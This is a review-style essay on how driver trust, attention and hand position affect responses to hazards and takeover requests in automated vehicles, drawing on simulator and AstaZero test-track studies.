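Hand position can show that a driver is getting ready to act before they do anything to the car, but it is easy to misread. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which 25 drivers went through eight near misses. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top). The supervised group averaged 3.60 and the conditional group 2.45, although their questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers interpreted the higher hand positions as a sign of lower trust, but they had told the supervised group, and not the conditional group, to keep their hands on the wheel. The difference may only show that people followed instructions. Within the conditional group, drivers who reported less distrust held the wheel higher,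 which is the opposite of what we would expect if higher hands meant lower trust.

Pedal and steering records show exactly when and how hard a driver intervened, and they matter most for predicting crashes. But they don't show whether a driver intervened out of distrust or reflex, or whether one who did nothing was trusting or inattentive. De Cet, Orsini and colleagues (2024), in *Do we trust automated vehicles?*, treated intervention as a sign of distrust, but found that drivers who reported more distracted and risky driving were less likely to intervene. Some of those who did nothing may therefore have been inattentive, or relaxed about danger in general. Training also affects which control people use. The Virginia team had emphasised that braking would switch off the automation, which may be why more people reached for the wheel than for the brake.

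Walker (2024) recommends always supplementing trust questionnaires with other measures. For a scripted hazard, a sensible minimum would be a trust rating before and after the event, gaze in the seconds around it, and a record of how the driver used the controls. It would also help to ask drivers afterwards, especially those who did nothing, what they had seen and what they had expected the car to do.

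### How trust changes after a hazard

Ebinger and colleagues gave 40 people three drives of about 15 minutes each in a simulated car with conditional automation. Participants could watch YouTube but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7, takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive, and the share of time spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. Trust and both forms of reliance fell together, but these group averages don't show that the people who lost the most trust were the ones who took over. The team changed the weather, the car's behaviour and the money at once, so it's unclear which mattered most.

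In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31% on average when this happened early in the drive and by 35% when it happened late, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 20 drivers with the early failure, trust recovered fully before the drive ended. These drivers watched the road more after the failure, but their monitoring returned to normal sooner than their trust did. A researcher measuring trust by gaze alone would have concluded that it recovered earlier than drivers reported.

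Trust recovered more slowly in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), in which 122 students took seven simulated drives with a critical hazard in the fourth. The car avoided the hazard for some students, prompted others to take over, and failed to respond for the rest. Trust dropped in the last two groups and had not returned to its earlier level by the end of the seventh drive. It didn't change in the group whose car avoided the hazard, which suggests that people were reacting to the car's performance and not just to being frightened.

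By contrast, De Cet and colleagues found that 57 drivers aged 21 to 29 trusted a car with supervised automation less after the trial than before, even though it was programmed to avoid every collision. Trust fell most among those who had intervened, possibly because a driver who takes over never finds out that the car would have avoided the collision, and may conclude that they prevented a crash. Or the drivers whom the car frightened most may have been the ones who both intervened and lost trust. A trust rating taken just before each intervention would help to separate these explanations.

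Low trust doesn't always go with poor driver performance, either. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, gave each participant 16 simulator trials. Drivers trusted the automation less when it missed a hazard than when it raised a false alarm, but they did their own part of the task better after the misses.

Nkusi and colleagues measured trust for longer, over five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart. Their 45 participants used supervised automation in a simulated city and rated their trust before and after each drive. The car handled everything for 22 of them until the last drive. It issued five takeover requests per drive to the other 23, each with four seconds' notice. Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a construction barrier 50 m beyond it. It gave no warning, and the display still showed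 the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 s from the sign to the barrier.

Trust ratings before each drive rose over the study, but average trust fell during the drive with the failure. In the group that had never received a takeover request, 19 of 22 drivers intervened only after passing the sign, eight came within 1.5 s of a collision and two hit the barrier. In the group used to takeover requests, 15 of 23 intervened after the sign, four came within 1.5 s and one crashed. This second group reacted faster (p = 0.039) and reported lower trust overall, averaging 3.21 compared with 3.54.

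The researchers conclude that the takeover requests kept trust at a more realistic level and improved drivers' responses. But the group given the requests already trusted the car less before its first drive (p = 0.017). The researchers ran the two groups as separate studies about six months apart, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The drivers given the requests had also practised taking over about two dozen times before the car failed, and practice alone could have made them faster, even if their trust had stayed the same.

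## Hazards the car neither handles nor announces

In the last drive of Nkusi's experiment, the car kept going towards a construction barrier while its display showed the automation working normally. A supervising driver then has to notice the danger and realise that the car will do nothing about it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a similar case on a real road, in which a car in supervised automation hit a works vehicle in December 2022 without giving any warning.

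The Volvo tests at AstaZero examined in unusual detail how drivers cope with such hazards. The 76 drivers described so far took part in the second and third of three experiments. In the first, with 30 drivers, the car did stop for the obstacle.

### Three experiments at AstaZero

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* covers all three experiments, which gave drivers progressively more help. In the first, the researchers told drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should supervise it and could override it at any time. Drivers had to keep their hands off the wheel to avoid steering by accident. They couldn't use their phones, but nothing reminded them to watch the road.

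Their attention dropped sharply within half an hour. Eleven of the 30 drivers looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for more than 8 seconds at a time. The longest spell was 39.6 seconds, which the driver spent gazing at the middle of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. A test leader then asked the driver to brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator.

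The obstacle was a balloon car standing fully or partly in the lane. The test car started braking two seconds before it would have hit the balloon car, and stopped just short. Six of the 30 drivers steered away, only one of them before the braking began, and two of the six didn't know afterwards that they had steered. The braking came too early to show whether the other 24 would have crashed without it. In the later experiments, where the car never braked, even wary drivers typically began to steer less than two seconds before the obstacle. The first experiment is therefore only weak evidence about crashes, though it is good evidence about attention.

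In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility and the limits of the car's sensors. Whenever a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, a person in the back seat, who was watching the driver's face on video, triggered a message to look ahead. The reminders kept drivers from looking away for more than 8 seconds.

Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, the drivers came to the rubbish bag, and five hit it. The drift might have put drivers on their guard, but if they didn't react, the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, so those drivers may have learned that the car corrects its own mistakes.

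The 60 drivers in the third experiment attended a half-hour class, most of them between a day and two weeks before the drive. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they watched a video of a driver having to brake or steer round an obstacle that the car had missed. During the drive, all received reminders to watch the road, and half also received a reminder whenever their hands were off the wheel for more than 5 seconds.

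| Experiment | Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Class | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Class | Eyes | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Class | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

The class made little visible difference. Among drivers who had only eye reminders when they met the bag, 5 of 16 crashed after reading the manual and 4 of 15 after attending the class. The groups are too small to rule out a useful benefit, but explaining the car's limits did not solve the problem.

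A simulator experiment in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives another reason to doubt that instructions prepare drivers. The car braked hard for no reason, and drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. The researchers had given 16 of the 32 drivers the information found in real car manuals. Twenty-five drivers failed to cancel the braking, so at least nine of them had received that information.

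Holding the wheel didn't seem to help at AstaZero either. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with a hands-on-wheel rule crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without one. Including the 16 people who had only read the manual, 12 of the 46 drivers without the rule crashed, but that comparison is less fair. Groups of this size could miss a fairly large effect, but the crash rate was no lower with the rule in either comparison. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group were holding the wheel 15 seconds before they hit the object.

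### The last eleven seconds

Pipkorn and colleagues went through the videos frame by frame to time each driver's reaction. By their timing, the object was first visible from the crest, when the car was 206 m, or about 11 seconds, away. The lead car blocked the view of it again about 8 seconds before the car would reach it, started to swerve at 3.5 seconds and had fully revealed it by 2.5 seconds.

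The earlier paper gives slightly different figures, with the first view at 14 seconds and the swerve about 20 m from the bag, rather than the 60 m that Pipkorn and colleagues give. The distances probably refer to different cars. If the lead car was 20 m from the bag when the test car was 60 m away, the test car was about two seconds behind, which is an ordinary gap. The papers also differ on who was driving, though participants saw the same smooth driving either way. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* describes special software with a safety driver as backup, whereas Pipkorn and colleagues describe a Wizard-of-Oz car.

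Many drivers noticed something early but waited to steer. Pipkorn's team recorded the first visible sign of surprise, such as a driver craning their neck to see down the road. Half the drivers in the third experiment had shown such a sign by about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, which was four seconds before the lead car swerved. The median driver began to steer 1.58 seconds before the object without the hands-on rule and 1.31 seconds before it with the rule, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.53).

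All 55 drivers who avoided the object started steering at least a second before reaching it. Only about half of the 21 drivers who crashed steered at all, and those who did generally started later. Few drivers braked, including only six of the 55 who avoided the object.

A second's delay matters a great deal at this point. Suppose the driver has to move the car 1.5 m sideways to miss the object. With a steady sideways acceleration a, the car moves at²/2 in time t, so the driver needs an acceleration of:

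a = 2 × 1.5 / t²

A driver who steers with 1.9 seconds left needs about 0.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, a gentle change of line. With 1.1 seconds left they need 2.5 m/s², a firm swerve, and with 0.6 seconds left they need more than 8 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The real figures are somewhat higher, because a car takes a moment to respond to the wheel. As the driver waits, the required acceleration rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

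The 1.9 and 1.1 seconds are close to what Pipkorn and colleagues found when they grouped the drivers by trust. After the event, each driver rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle it. Trust was low for 26 drivers, high for 46 and in the middle for four. The low-trust drivers began steering a median of 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, and the high-trust drivers 1.10 seconds before. Among drivers who didn't already have a hand on the wheel, those with high trust reached for it more than a second later than those with low trust. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

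### Waiting for the car to act

The Volvo researchers call their explanation *expectation mismatch*. The drivers saw the object and understood what it was, but they wrongly expected the car to brake or steer. The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

The interviews fit this explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. One driver who hit the bag recalled being "almost on my way to steer" before deciding that the car would do it. Others pointed out that the car had kept its lane and its distance without error for half an hour. The researchers had also told participants that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving", a phrase that does not suggest that the driver is responsible for emergency steering.

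Another possible explanation is inattentional blindness, in which people look at something without noticing it. Ten of the 21 crashers said they hadn't noticed the object before the lead car swerved, although their eyes were on the road when it first came into view. They would have had several seconds less to prepare. But inattentional blindness doesn't explain why some of them did nothing once the object was in full view, and most of the crashers in the third experiment said they realised they had to act, but too late. The two explanations could both be true, because a driver who expects the car to deal with obstacles has less reason to look for them.

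Some drivers may have let the car crash mainly because they assumed the test was safe. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some participants correctly noted that this was a controlled test in which hitting the object probably wouldn't be dangerous. If several of the 21 reasoned this way, the crash rate overstates how often people misjudge the automation.

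The trust ratings are the most striking evidence for expectation mismatch. If trust had nothing to do with crashing, the chance that all 21 drivers who crashed would be among the 46 with high trust would be about one in 400,000. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome could have influenced them. A driver who had just steered round a bag could reasonably conclude that they hadn't trusted the car, while a driver who had sat still and hit it may have found it more comfortable to say they had trusted the car than to say they had frozen.

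Some evidence suggests that what the car had just done affected the ratings. In the first experiment, where the car stopped by itself, drivers rated their trust at about 6 out of 7. In the other two, where it didn't, the average was 4.5. The instructions also differed, so whether the car stopped may not explain the whole gap. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that their trust results show an association, not a cause.

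Evidence from before the crash avoids this problem, because the crash can't have changed where people looked beforehand. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined where the same drivers had looked during the preceding half hour. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, stared at it too fixedly or responded slowly to the reminders. About 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. These patterns are signs of poor engagement, not direct measures of trust. If both too little and too much looking count as warning signs, researchers should test the patterns on new drivers before relying on them.

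Changing people's trust before the hazard is a better test of cause and effect. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler that varied how researchers introduced the system and found more collisions when trust was high. So trust probably delays drivers' responses, though the AstaZero ratings likely overstate how neatly trust separates drivers who crash from those who don't.

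### Prediction and looming

Pipkorn and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, predictive processing, which they take from *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018). According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts upcoming sensory input and tries to keep the difference between the prediction and the actual input small, either by revising the prediction or by acting on the world so that the prediction comes true.

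In driving, the important signal is looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina as the driver approaches it. Someone driving by hand expects little looming, so when an obstacle looms, the mismatch between expected and actual looming builds up until the driver brakes or steers. A supervising driver who expects the car to brake also expects some looming first, because a braking car gets closer to the obstacle before it stops. The same looming therefore produces a smaller mismatch, and the driver acts later.

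Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues that fits this idea. The car's adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, failed without warning when that vehicle braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait for the car to brake because that system never brakes for traffic.

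The two obstacles at AstaZero allow a rough test of the simplest version of this mechanism. An object of width w at distance d fills an angle of roughly w/d. If the car approaches at speed v and would arrive in T seconds, that angle grows at a rate of:

w / (vT²)

The image of a wider object reaches a given rate of growth, or looming, earlier in the approach. The time left before impact at that point is proportional to the square root of the object's width. If the balloon car was three times as wide as the bag, drivers who steered at a fixed rate of looming, 1.3 seconds before reaching the bag, should have steered about 2.3 seconds before reaching the balloon car.

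The balloon car surprised drivers 8.5 seconds before they reached it, two seconds earlier than the bag did, but Pipkorn and colleagues found no significant difference in when drivers touched the wheel or steered. With 30 drivers per obstacle, a difference of nearly a second should have been detectable, since the team detected a smaller one between trust groups. The balloon car stood partly outside the lane, so drivers may have felt able to swerve later, which could have hidden some of the effect of the earlier surprise.

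The theory can accommodate this by replacing looming with the time left before impact. Drivers can judge that time from the size of the image divided by its rate of growth, which equals T whatever the object's width. But this flexibility is also a weakness, because the theory allows several explanations for why only some of the high-trust drivers crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers who crashed may have stopped predicting looming altogether, resumed too late or accumulated the evidence more slowly, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. As a sharper test, they propose adding a warning to the same hazard to see whether it makes drivers begin predicting, and therefore acting, sooner. Expectation mismatch doesn't depend on the answer, because a driver can wait for the car to brake whether or not looming ends the wait.

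### When the automation itself fails

The bag exposed a *system limitation*, since the car was working as designed. In a *silent failure*, the automation stops working properly without warning the driver. Pipkorn and colleagues insist on the distinction because a driver can read about limitations in a manual, but not about a fault that nobody predicted.

The two may look identical to the driver, and researchers use the terms inconsistently. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use "silent failure" for any hazard that the car misses without warning, which would include the bag. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car headed for a motorcycle in every automated drive. The researchers called this a silent failure, although they had told drivers that the system might misdetect objects and cause collisions. For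 comparing studies, what drivers were told beforehand matters more than the term used for the event.

*Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of how drivers respond when automation fails. ("NDRTs" are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty people in the University of Leeds simulator travelled along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) with their hands off the wheel. Twelve times for each participant, the automation switched off and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, which drivers could easily miss. No alarm sounded, but an icon on the dashboard changed. In one drive, participants only had to read words aloud from road signs. In the other, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

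The drivers took back control after all 360 failures. They averaged about 1.5 seconds when they were only reading signs and 2.2 seconds when they also had the arrows task. One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but the rest of the analysis makes the order clear. In 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, the car's centre crossed into another lane before the driver recovered, and 35 of those cases occurred during the arrows task.

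Drivers responded faster in bends (1.5 seconds) than on straight roads (2.4 seconds), presumably because a car that stops steering in a bend visibly heads the wrong way. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, likewise found that response times depended on how severe the steering failure was and how mentally busy the driver was. Despite the faster responses in bends, 32 of the Leeds drivers' 50 lane departures happened there, because a car that stops steering in a bend leaves its lane sooner.

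The Leeds drivers detected every failure, which looks much better than the results at AstaZero, but they had read that the automation would fail at set points in the drive. They also got faster with practice, from 2.2 seconds at the first failure in a drive to 1.6 at the third. The closest comparison at AstaZero is the slow drift into the next lane, which six of 16 drivers left uncorrected. Their manual had told them to supervise the car but not that it was about to fail. The two drifts differed in other ways, but the contrast matches the expectation account, which predicts that drivers who know the automation will fail don't wait for the car to correct itself.

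Holding the wheel may also help more with steering failures than with obstacles. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better?*, found that drivers holding the wheel took an average of 3.7 seconds to start steering after a silent failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off the wheel. All the hands-on drivers acted before their car crossed the lane boundary. This is compatible with the AstaZero result. When the steering fails, drivers holding the wheel may feel the change, and their hands are already in place to correct it. They can't feel a bag in the road through the wheel, and the position of their hands matters only once they have decided to act.

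If wrong predictions cause the trouble, showing drivers what the car has detected might help. Wang and colleagues tried this with 48 drivers in a simulator, using a display that appeared to lie on the road ahead. One version drew boxes round the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another drew the car's planned path, which might run straight through the hazard. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the path most increased their trust. Every driver who crashed at AstaZero reported high trust, so awareness is probably the better goal.

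### Hazards by day and after dark

None of the AstaZero drivers met the bag while driving by hand, so nobody knows how many would have hit it without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared driving with and without automation, using milder hazards. Forty-eight people each took four nine-minute drives through a simulated town at 30 mph (48 km/h). They drove by hand and with hands-off supervised automation, once each in daylight and once each after dark. Each drive contained six events, in which either a pedestrian approached from the left or right or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the driver's path. Half of the events developed into real hazards, and in the other half the pedestrian or car stopped in time.

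Eye tracking showed that automation did not significantly affect how soon drivers looked at the hazards that developed, but it did delay their braking or steering. The table gives the average time of the first such response, measured from the moment the event became a real hazard, so a negative number means the driver acted before then.

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervised automation | Delay |
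|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

Darkness had almost the opposite effect. Drivers looked at pedestrians coming from the left about half a second later in the dark, although for pedestrians who crossed, the delay narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Darkness did not significantly delay braking or steering for any of the hazards, and it didn't worsen the effect of automation. Participants drove through a projected night scene during working hours, so the results don't cover drivers who are tired because it is late at night.

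Lee and colleagues suggest that expectation mismatch may explain the delay under automation, as at AstaZero. That explanation seems less convincing here, because the researchers had told drivers that the car could not detect or respond to any hazard, and the drivers then saw it fail to respond to one event after another. Anyone who still expected it to brake had several chances to learn that it would not, but repetition made no significant difference to most of the measures.

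The team also suggested that hands-off drivers need time to reach the wheel, which surely explains part of the delay. Earlier research cited in the German study of phantom braking put this time at about 0.3 seconds, which would account for nearly half of the delay for the pedestrian from the right and about 30% for the other two hazards. The instructions may explain some of the rest. Drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any touch of the brake switched it off, whereas someone driving by hand can slow down a little for a pedestrian who might step out and lose nothing if the pedestrian stops.

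The events in which the hazard never developed support this reading. After dark, the odds that a driver would react to a pedestrian who approached from the right and then stopped were about 14 times higher when driving by hand than when supervising the car, though with so few reactions the true figure could be anywhere from 3.5 to 55. Supervising drivers were waiting to see whether they were needed. The measure may also overstate how often manual drivers reacted, because the researchers counted any steering of more than two degrees as a response, and people steering by hand constantly make small corrections.

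Drivers can look at a hazard without recognising it, which may be why other research seems to disagree with the eye-tracking result. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that psychologists at Macquarie University found drivers were slower to recognise hazards when using automation and tended to overestimate how ready they were to respond.

How much the delay matters depends on the time available. In the Leeds simulator, the pedestrian from the left became a real hazard two seconds before the car would arrive. At 30 mph, with the braking of 7 m/s² assumed earlier, a driver has to react within about a second of that moment to stop in time. The average supervising driver reacted with 0.65 seconds to spare and the average manual driver with 1.6, so both would have stopped. But a supervising driver only 0.7 seconds slower than average would have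 hit the pedestrian.

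## Hazards announced by a takeover request

A takeover request should prevent the mistake that drivers made at AstaZero, where they saw an obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it. But someone who has been playing a game on a tablet has to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel within the time budget. Most experiments on conditional automation measure how long this takes and how well people drive afterwards.

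### The standard experiment

The usual design goes back to *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving-base BMW simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a takeover request. For 30 seconds of every 90, the participants worked on a visually demanding task on a tablet.

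After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with the task, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the dashboard. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the driver's lane. Half the drivers were 5 s away from it and half were 7 s away. The middle lane was free, so they could stop or steer around the crash. The automation switched off as soon as they braked or steered. Another 17 people encountered the same crash while driving manually, with no warning.

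Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Gold's team counted an input as deliberate if the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way. The average takeover time was 2.10 s with the 5 s budget and 2.89 s with the 7 s budget, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles. So drivers who had two more seconds took about 0.8 s longer to react, which left them about 1.2 s more for the manoeuvre.

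By the stopping formula used earlier, braking from 120 km/h at 7 m/s² takes up 2.4 s of the time budget. A driver who only brakes must therefore react within 2.6 s on a 5 s budget, or within 4.6 s on a 7 s budget. The average driver in both groups had time to stop, but with only half a second to spare in the 5 s group.

The manoeuvres were rough. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² with the 5 s budget and 5.7 m/s² with the 7 s budget, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for the people driving by hand. Two drivers in the 5 s group swerved onto the hard shoulder even though the middle lane was free. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

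Starting late may explain part of this roughness. When the crash came into view, the manual drivers already had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, while the automated group was looking at a tablet. In the 5 s condition, the manual drivers responded after an average of 1.2 s, excluding one who changed lanes before the crash was visible. That left them 3.8 s for the manoeuvre, compared with 2.9 s for the automated group. By the steering formula used earlier, the later start alone would require about 1.7 times as much acceleration, but the actual ratio was 2.4. The rest could come from poor awareness of the traffic, or from chance, since the 5 s comparison included only five manual drivers.

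### How long drivers take

Many researchers copied this design, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled the results of 129 studies. Liang and colleagues report that the average takeover time in that analysis was 2.72 s, with averages for the 520 experimental conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Drivers took longer when they had a longer time budget. Pipkorn's thesis adds that practice also affected takeover time, as did doing other tasks, especially those that involved holding something.

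Takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers, so some drivers can run short of time even though the average is 2.72 s and the usual budget is 7 s. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic at 120 km/h had a budget of 7 s and took 3.66 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 s. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long right-hand tail, about one driver in five would take more than 4.6 s, too late to stop by braking at 7 m/s². They could still steer, but dense traffic leaves less room for that.

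Liang and colleagues also calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 s for 1,143 takeovers in carmakers' test vehicles, and warn that times can differ considerably between real cars and simulators. The drivers probably differed as much as the settings did, because self-driving test cars usually carry trained safety drivers who are supposed to be watching the road, whereas most participants in takeover experiments are doing something else.

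Because takeover times vary so much, Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed budget. They propose that the car predict how long this driver will take in this situation and then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The budgets that ten studies recommended imply an average buffer of 6.0 s on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 s, or nearly 9 s in total. But eight of the ten studies recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one tested. The researchers might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them, so the 6 s buffer is better read as a minimum than as an optimum.

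The review also proposes an inverted U, in which longer time budgets improve the outcome up to a point and then make it worse. The initial improvement is well supported, but the case for a later decline rests mostly on comfort and efficiency. Drivers might also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues sketched the curve without fitting it to data, and one study they cite found that older people preferred a budget of 45 s to one of 15 s. For safety alone, the evidence fits a plateau at least as well as a decline.

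### A pedestrian and a crashed car

The crash in Gold's study was stationary, and the driver could see at once where it was and where to go. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared a crashed vehicle with a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there. Thirty-eight people each took six drives in a simulator, and on each drive a recorded voice asked them to take control. Before the request, they either had nothing else to do, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

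With no other task, drivers took an average of 15.1 s to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 s to deal with the crashed car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the car. The conversation and the memory task made no significant difference to either measure. The researchers conclude that the type of hazard matters more than distraction, and suggest that cars might give earlier or more urgent warnings about pedestrians.

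The paper's measure makes that suggestion hard to support. It runs from the driver's first input until the driver stops, changes lanes or passes the hazard, so it leaves out the time taken to react to the request. If two drivers clear the hazard at the same moment, the one who reacted a second sooner has a time one second longer. Braking harder also lengthens the time, because a slower car takes longer to reach the pedestrian. The 15 s could therefore reflect early, careful driving as easily as difficulty. The paper's analysis of brain activity also labels the pedestrian as the first event and the crash as the second. If every driver met them in that order, practice may have made the crash easier to handle.

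The result about distraction covers only tasks that leave the driver's eyes and hands free, unlike Gold's tablet task. Drivers rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a hazard is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road. If they neglected it, the task could hardly have harmed their driving.

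### Requests that come before the hazard

In Gold's experiment, the request and the crash arrived together, so drivers had to prepare and respond at the same time. Pipkorn separated the request from the hazard in the second track experiment in her thesis. Seventeen people followed another car to a simulated roadworks zone marked with cones. They did this three times, once driving manually, once after a shorter period of conditional automation and once after a longer one. During the automated periods, they played a game on a tablet. The request came 5 to 6 s before the car in front changed lanes and revealed the cones.

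Every driver took over and none hit a cone. They drove through the zone much as they had when driving by hand. The automated spells all lasted under 15 minutes, and their length made little difference. Pipkorn thinks the timing of the request probably explains why these results are so much better than those from simulators. By the time the cones appeared, drivers had put down the game and taken the wheel. But the cones were an easier hazard than a crash on a motorway, and by the third run drivers knew to expect them.

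A later experiment removed most of that advantage. For *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the cut-out with the balloon car at AstaZero. Each driver met the balloon car once, after half an hour. The hidden driver now simulated conditional automation, and the car issued a request either 9 s or 18 s before it would reach the balloon car. Drivers took over by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 s. A comparison group steered for themselves with adaptive cruise control and got no request. The times in the table are averages, measured from the request.

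| | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand on the wheel | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Automation switched off | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road from then on | – | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

In the earlier tests, 8 of the 30 people who met the balloon car while supervising the automation hit it, compared with none of the 33 who got a takeover request. If the two arrangements were equally safe, the chance of all eight crashes falling in the supervised group would be about 1 in 660. The researchers ran the experiments separately and didn't randomly assign drivers between them, but it's hard to think of another difference that would explain so large a gap. Expectation mismatch explains it well, because a driver who has just switched off the automation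 has no reason to wait for it to steer.

All 15 drivers using cruise control, who had to steer, avoided the balloon car and said they had noticed it before the car in front swerved. This helps to interpret the earlier crashes, because it shows that people could avoid the hazard without any warning, at least when they were steering.

None of the 33 drivers crashed, but a true crash rate of up to about 9% would still be compatible with that result. Three people in the 18 s group were slow to take over. Two of them pressed the buttons wrongly, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. If they had been in the 9 s group, they might have reached the balloon car before they were ready.

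An earlier review by McDonald and colleagues had suggested that drivers take 0.27 s longer for every extra second of time budget, which would predict a difference of 2.4 s between the two groups. The observed difference was 0.6 s, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to 1.8 s. The relationship in the older studies may hold only when drivers can already see the obstacle and judge how long they can safely wait. When the request came early, the obstacle was not yet visible, and both groups had the same 6 s countdown on the dashboard.

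It is less clear how drivers used the additional time, because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract says that drivers given the early request braked sooner, even before the car in front swerved. The results section says that most of the drivers in that group who braked did so after the swerve, and that it was the 9 s group that braked earlier. The speed records fit the abstract better, since only the group with the early request slowed down on average.

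### Where drivers look after a request

A driver can switch off the automation before knowing what is on the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied this in real traffic around Gothenburg, at speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h. Thirty Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that a person drove from the back seat. The researchers had told them that this person was only supervising the automation. Each employee received four takeover requests for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the motorway, and the researchers staged no hazards.

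Participants looked at the road about 41% of the time during automated driving, compared with 75% during manual driving. In automated driving, 7% of their glances away from the road lasted more than 20 s, and one lasted about five minutes. The longest glance away during manual driving was 3.6 s.

The request drew drivers' eyes away from the road. When it sounded, 37% of gaze was on the road ahead, but a second later only 8% was, because drivers had looked down at the dashboard to see what the request was. Over the 6 s they had to take over, the median share of gaze on the road was 34%, lower than during automated driving. From about 15 s after the request, drivers looked at the road 71% of the time, about the same as in manual driving. The pattern was much the same for all four requests.

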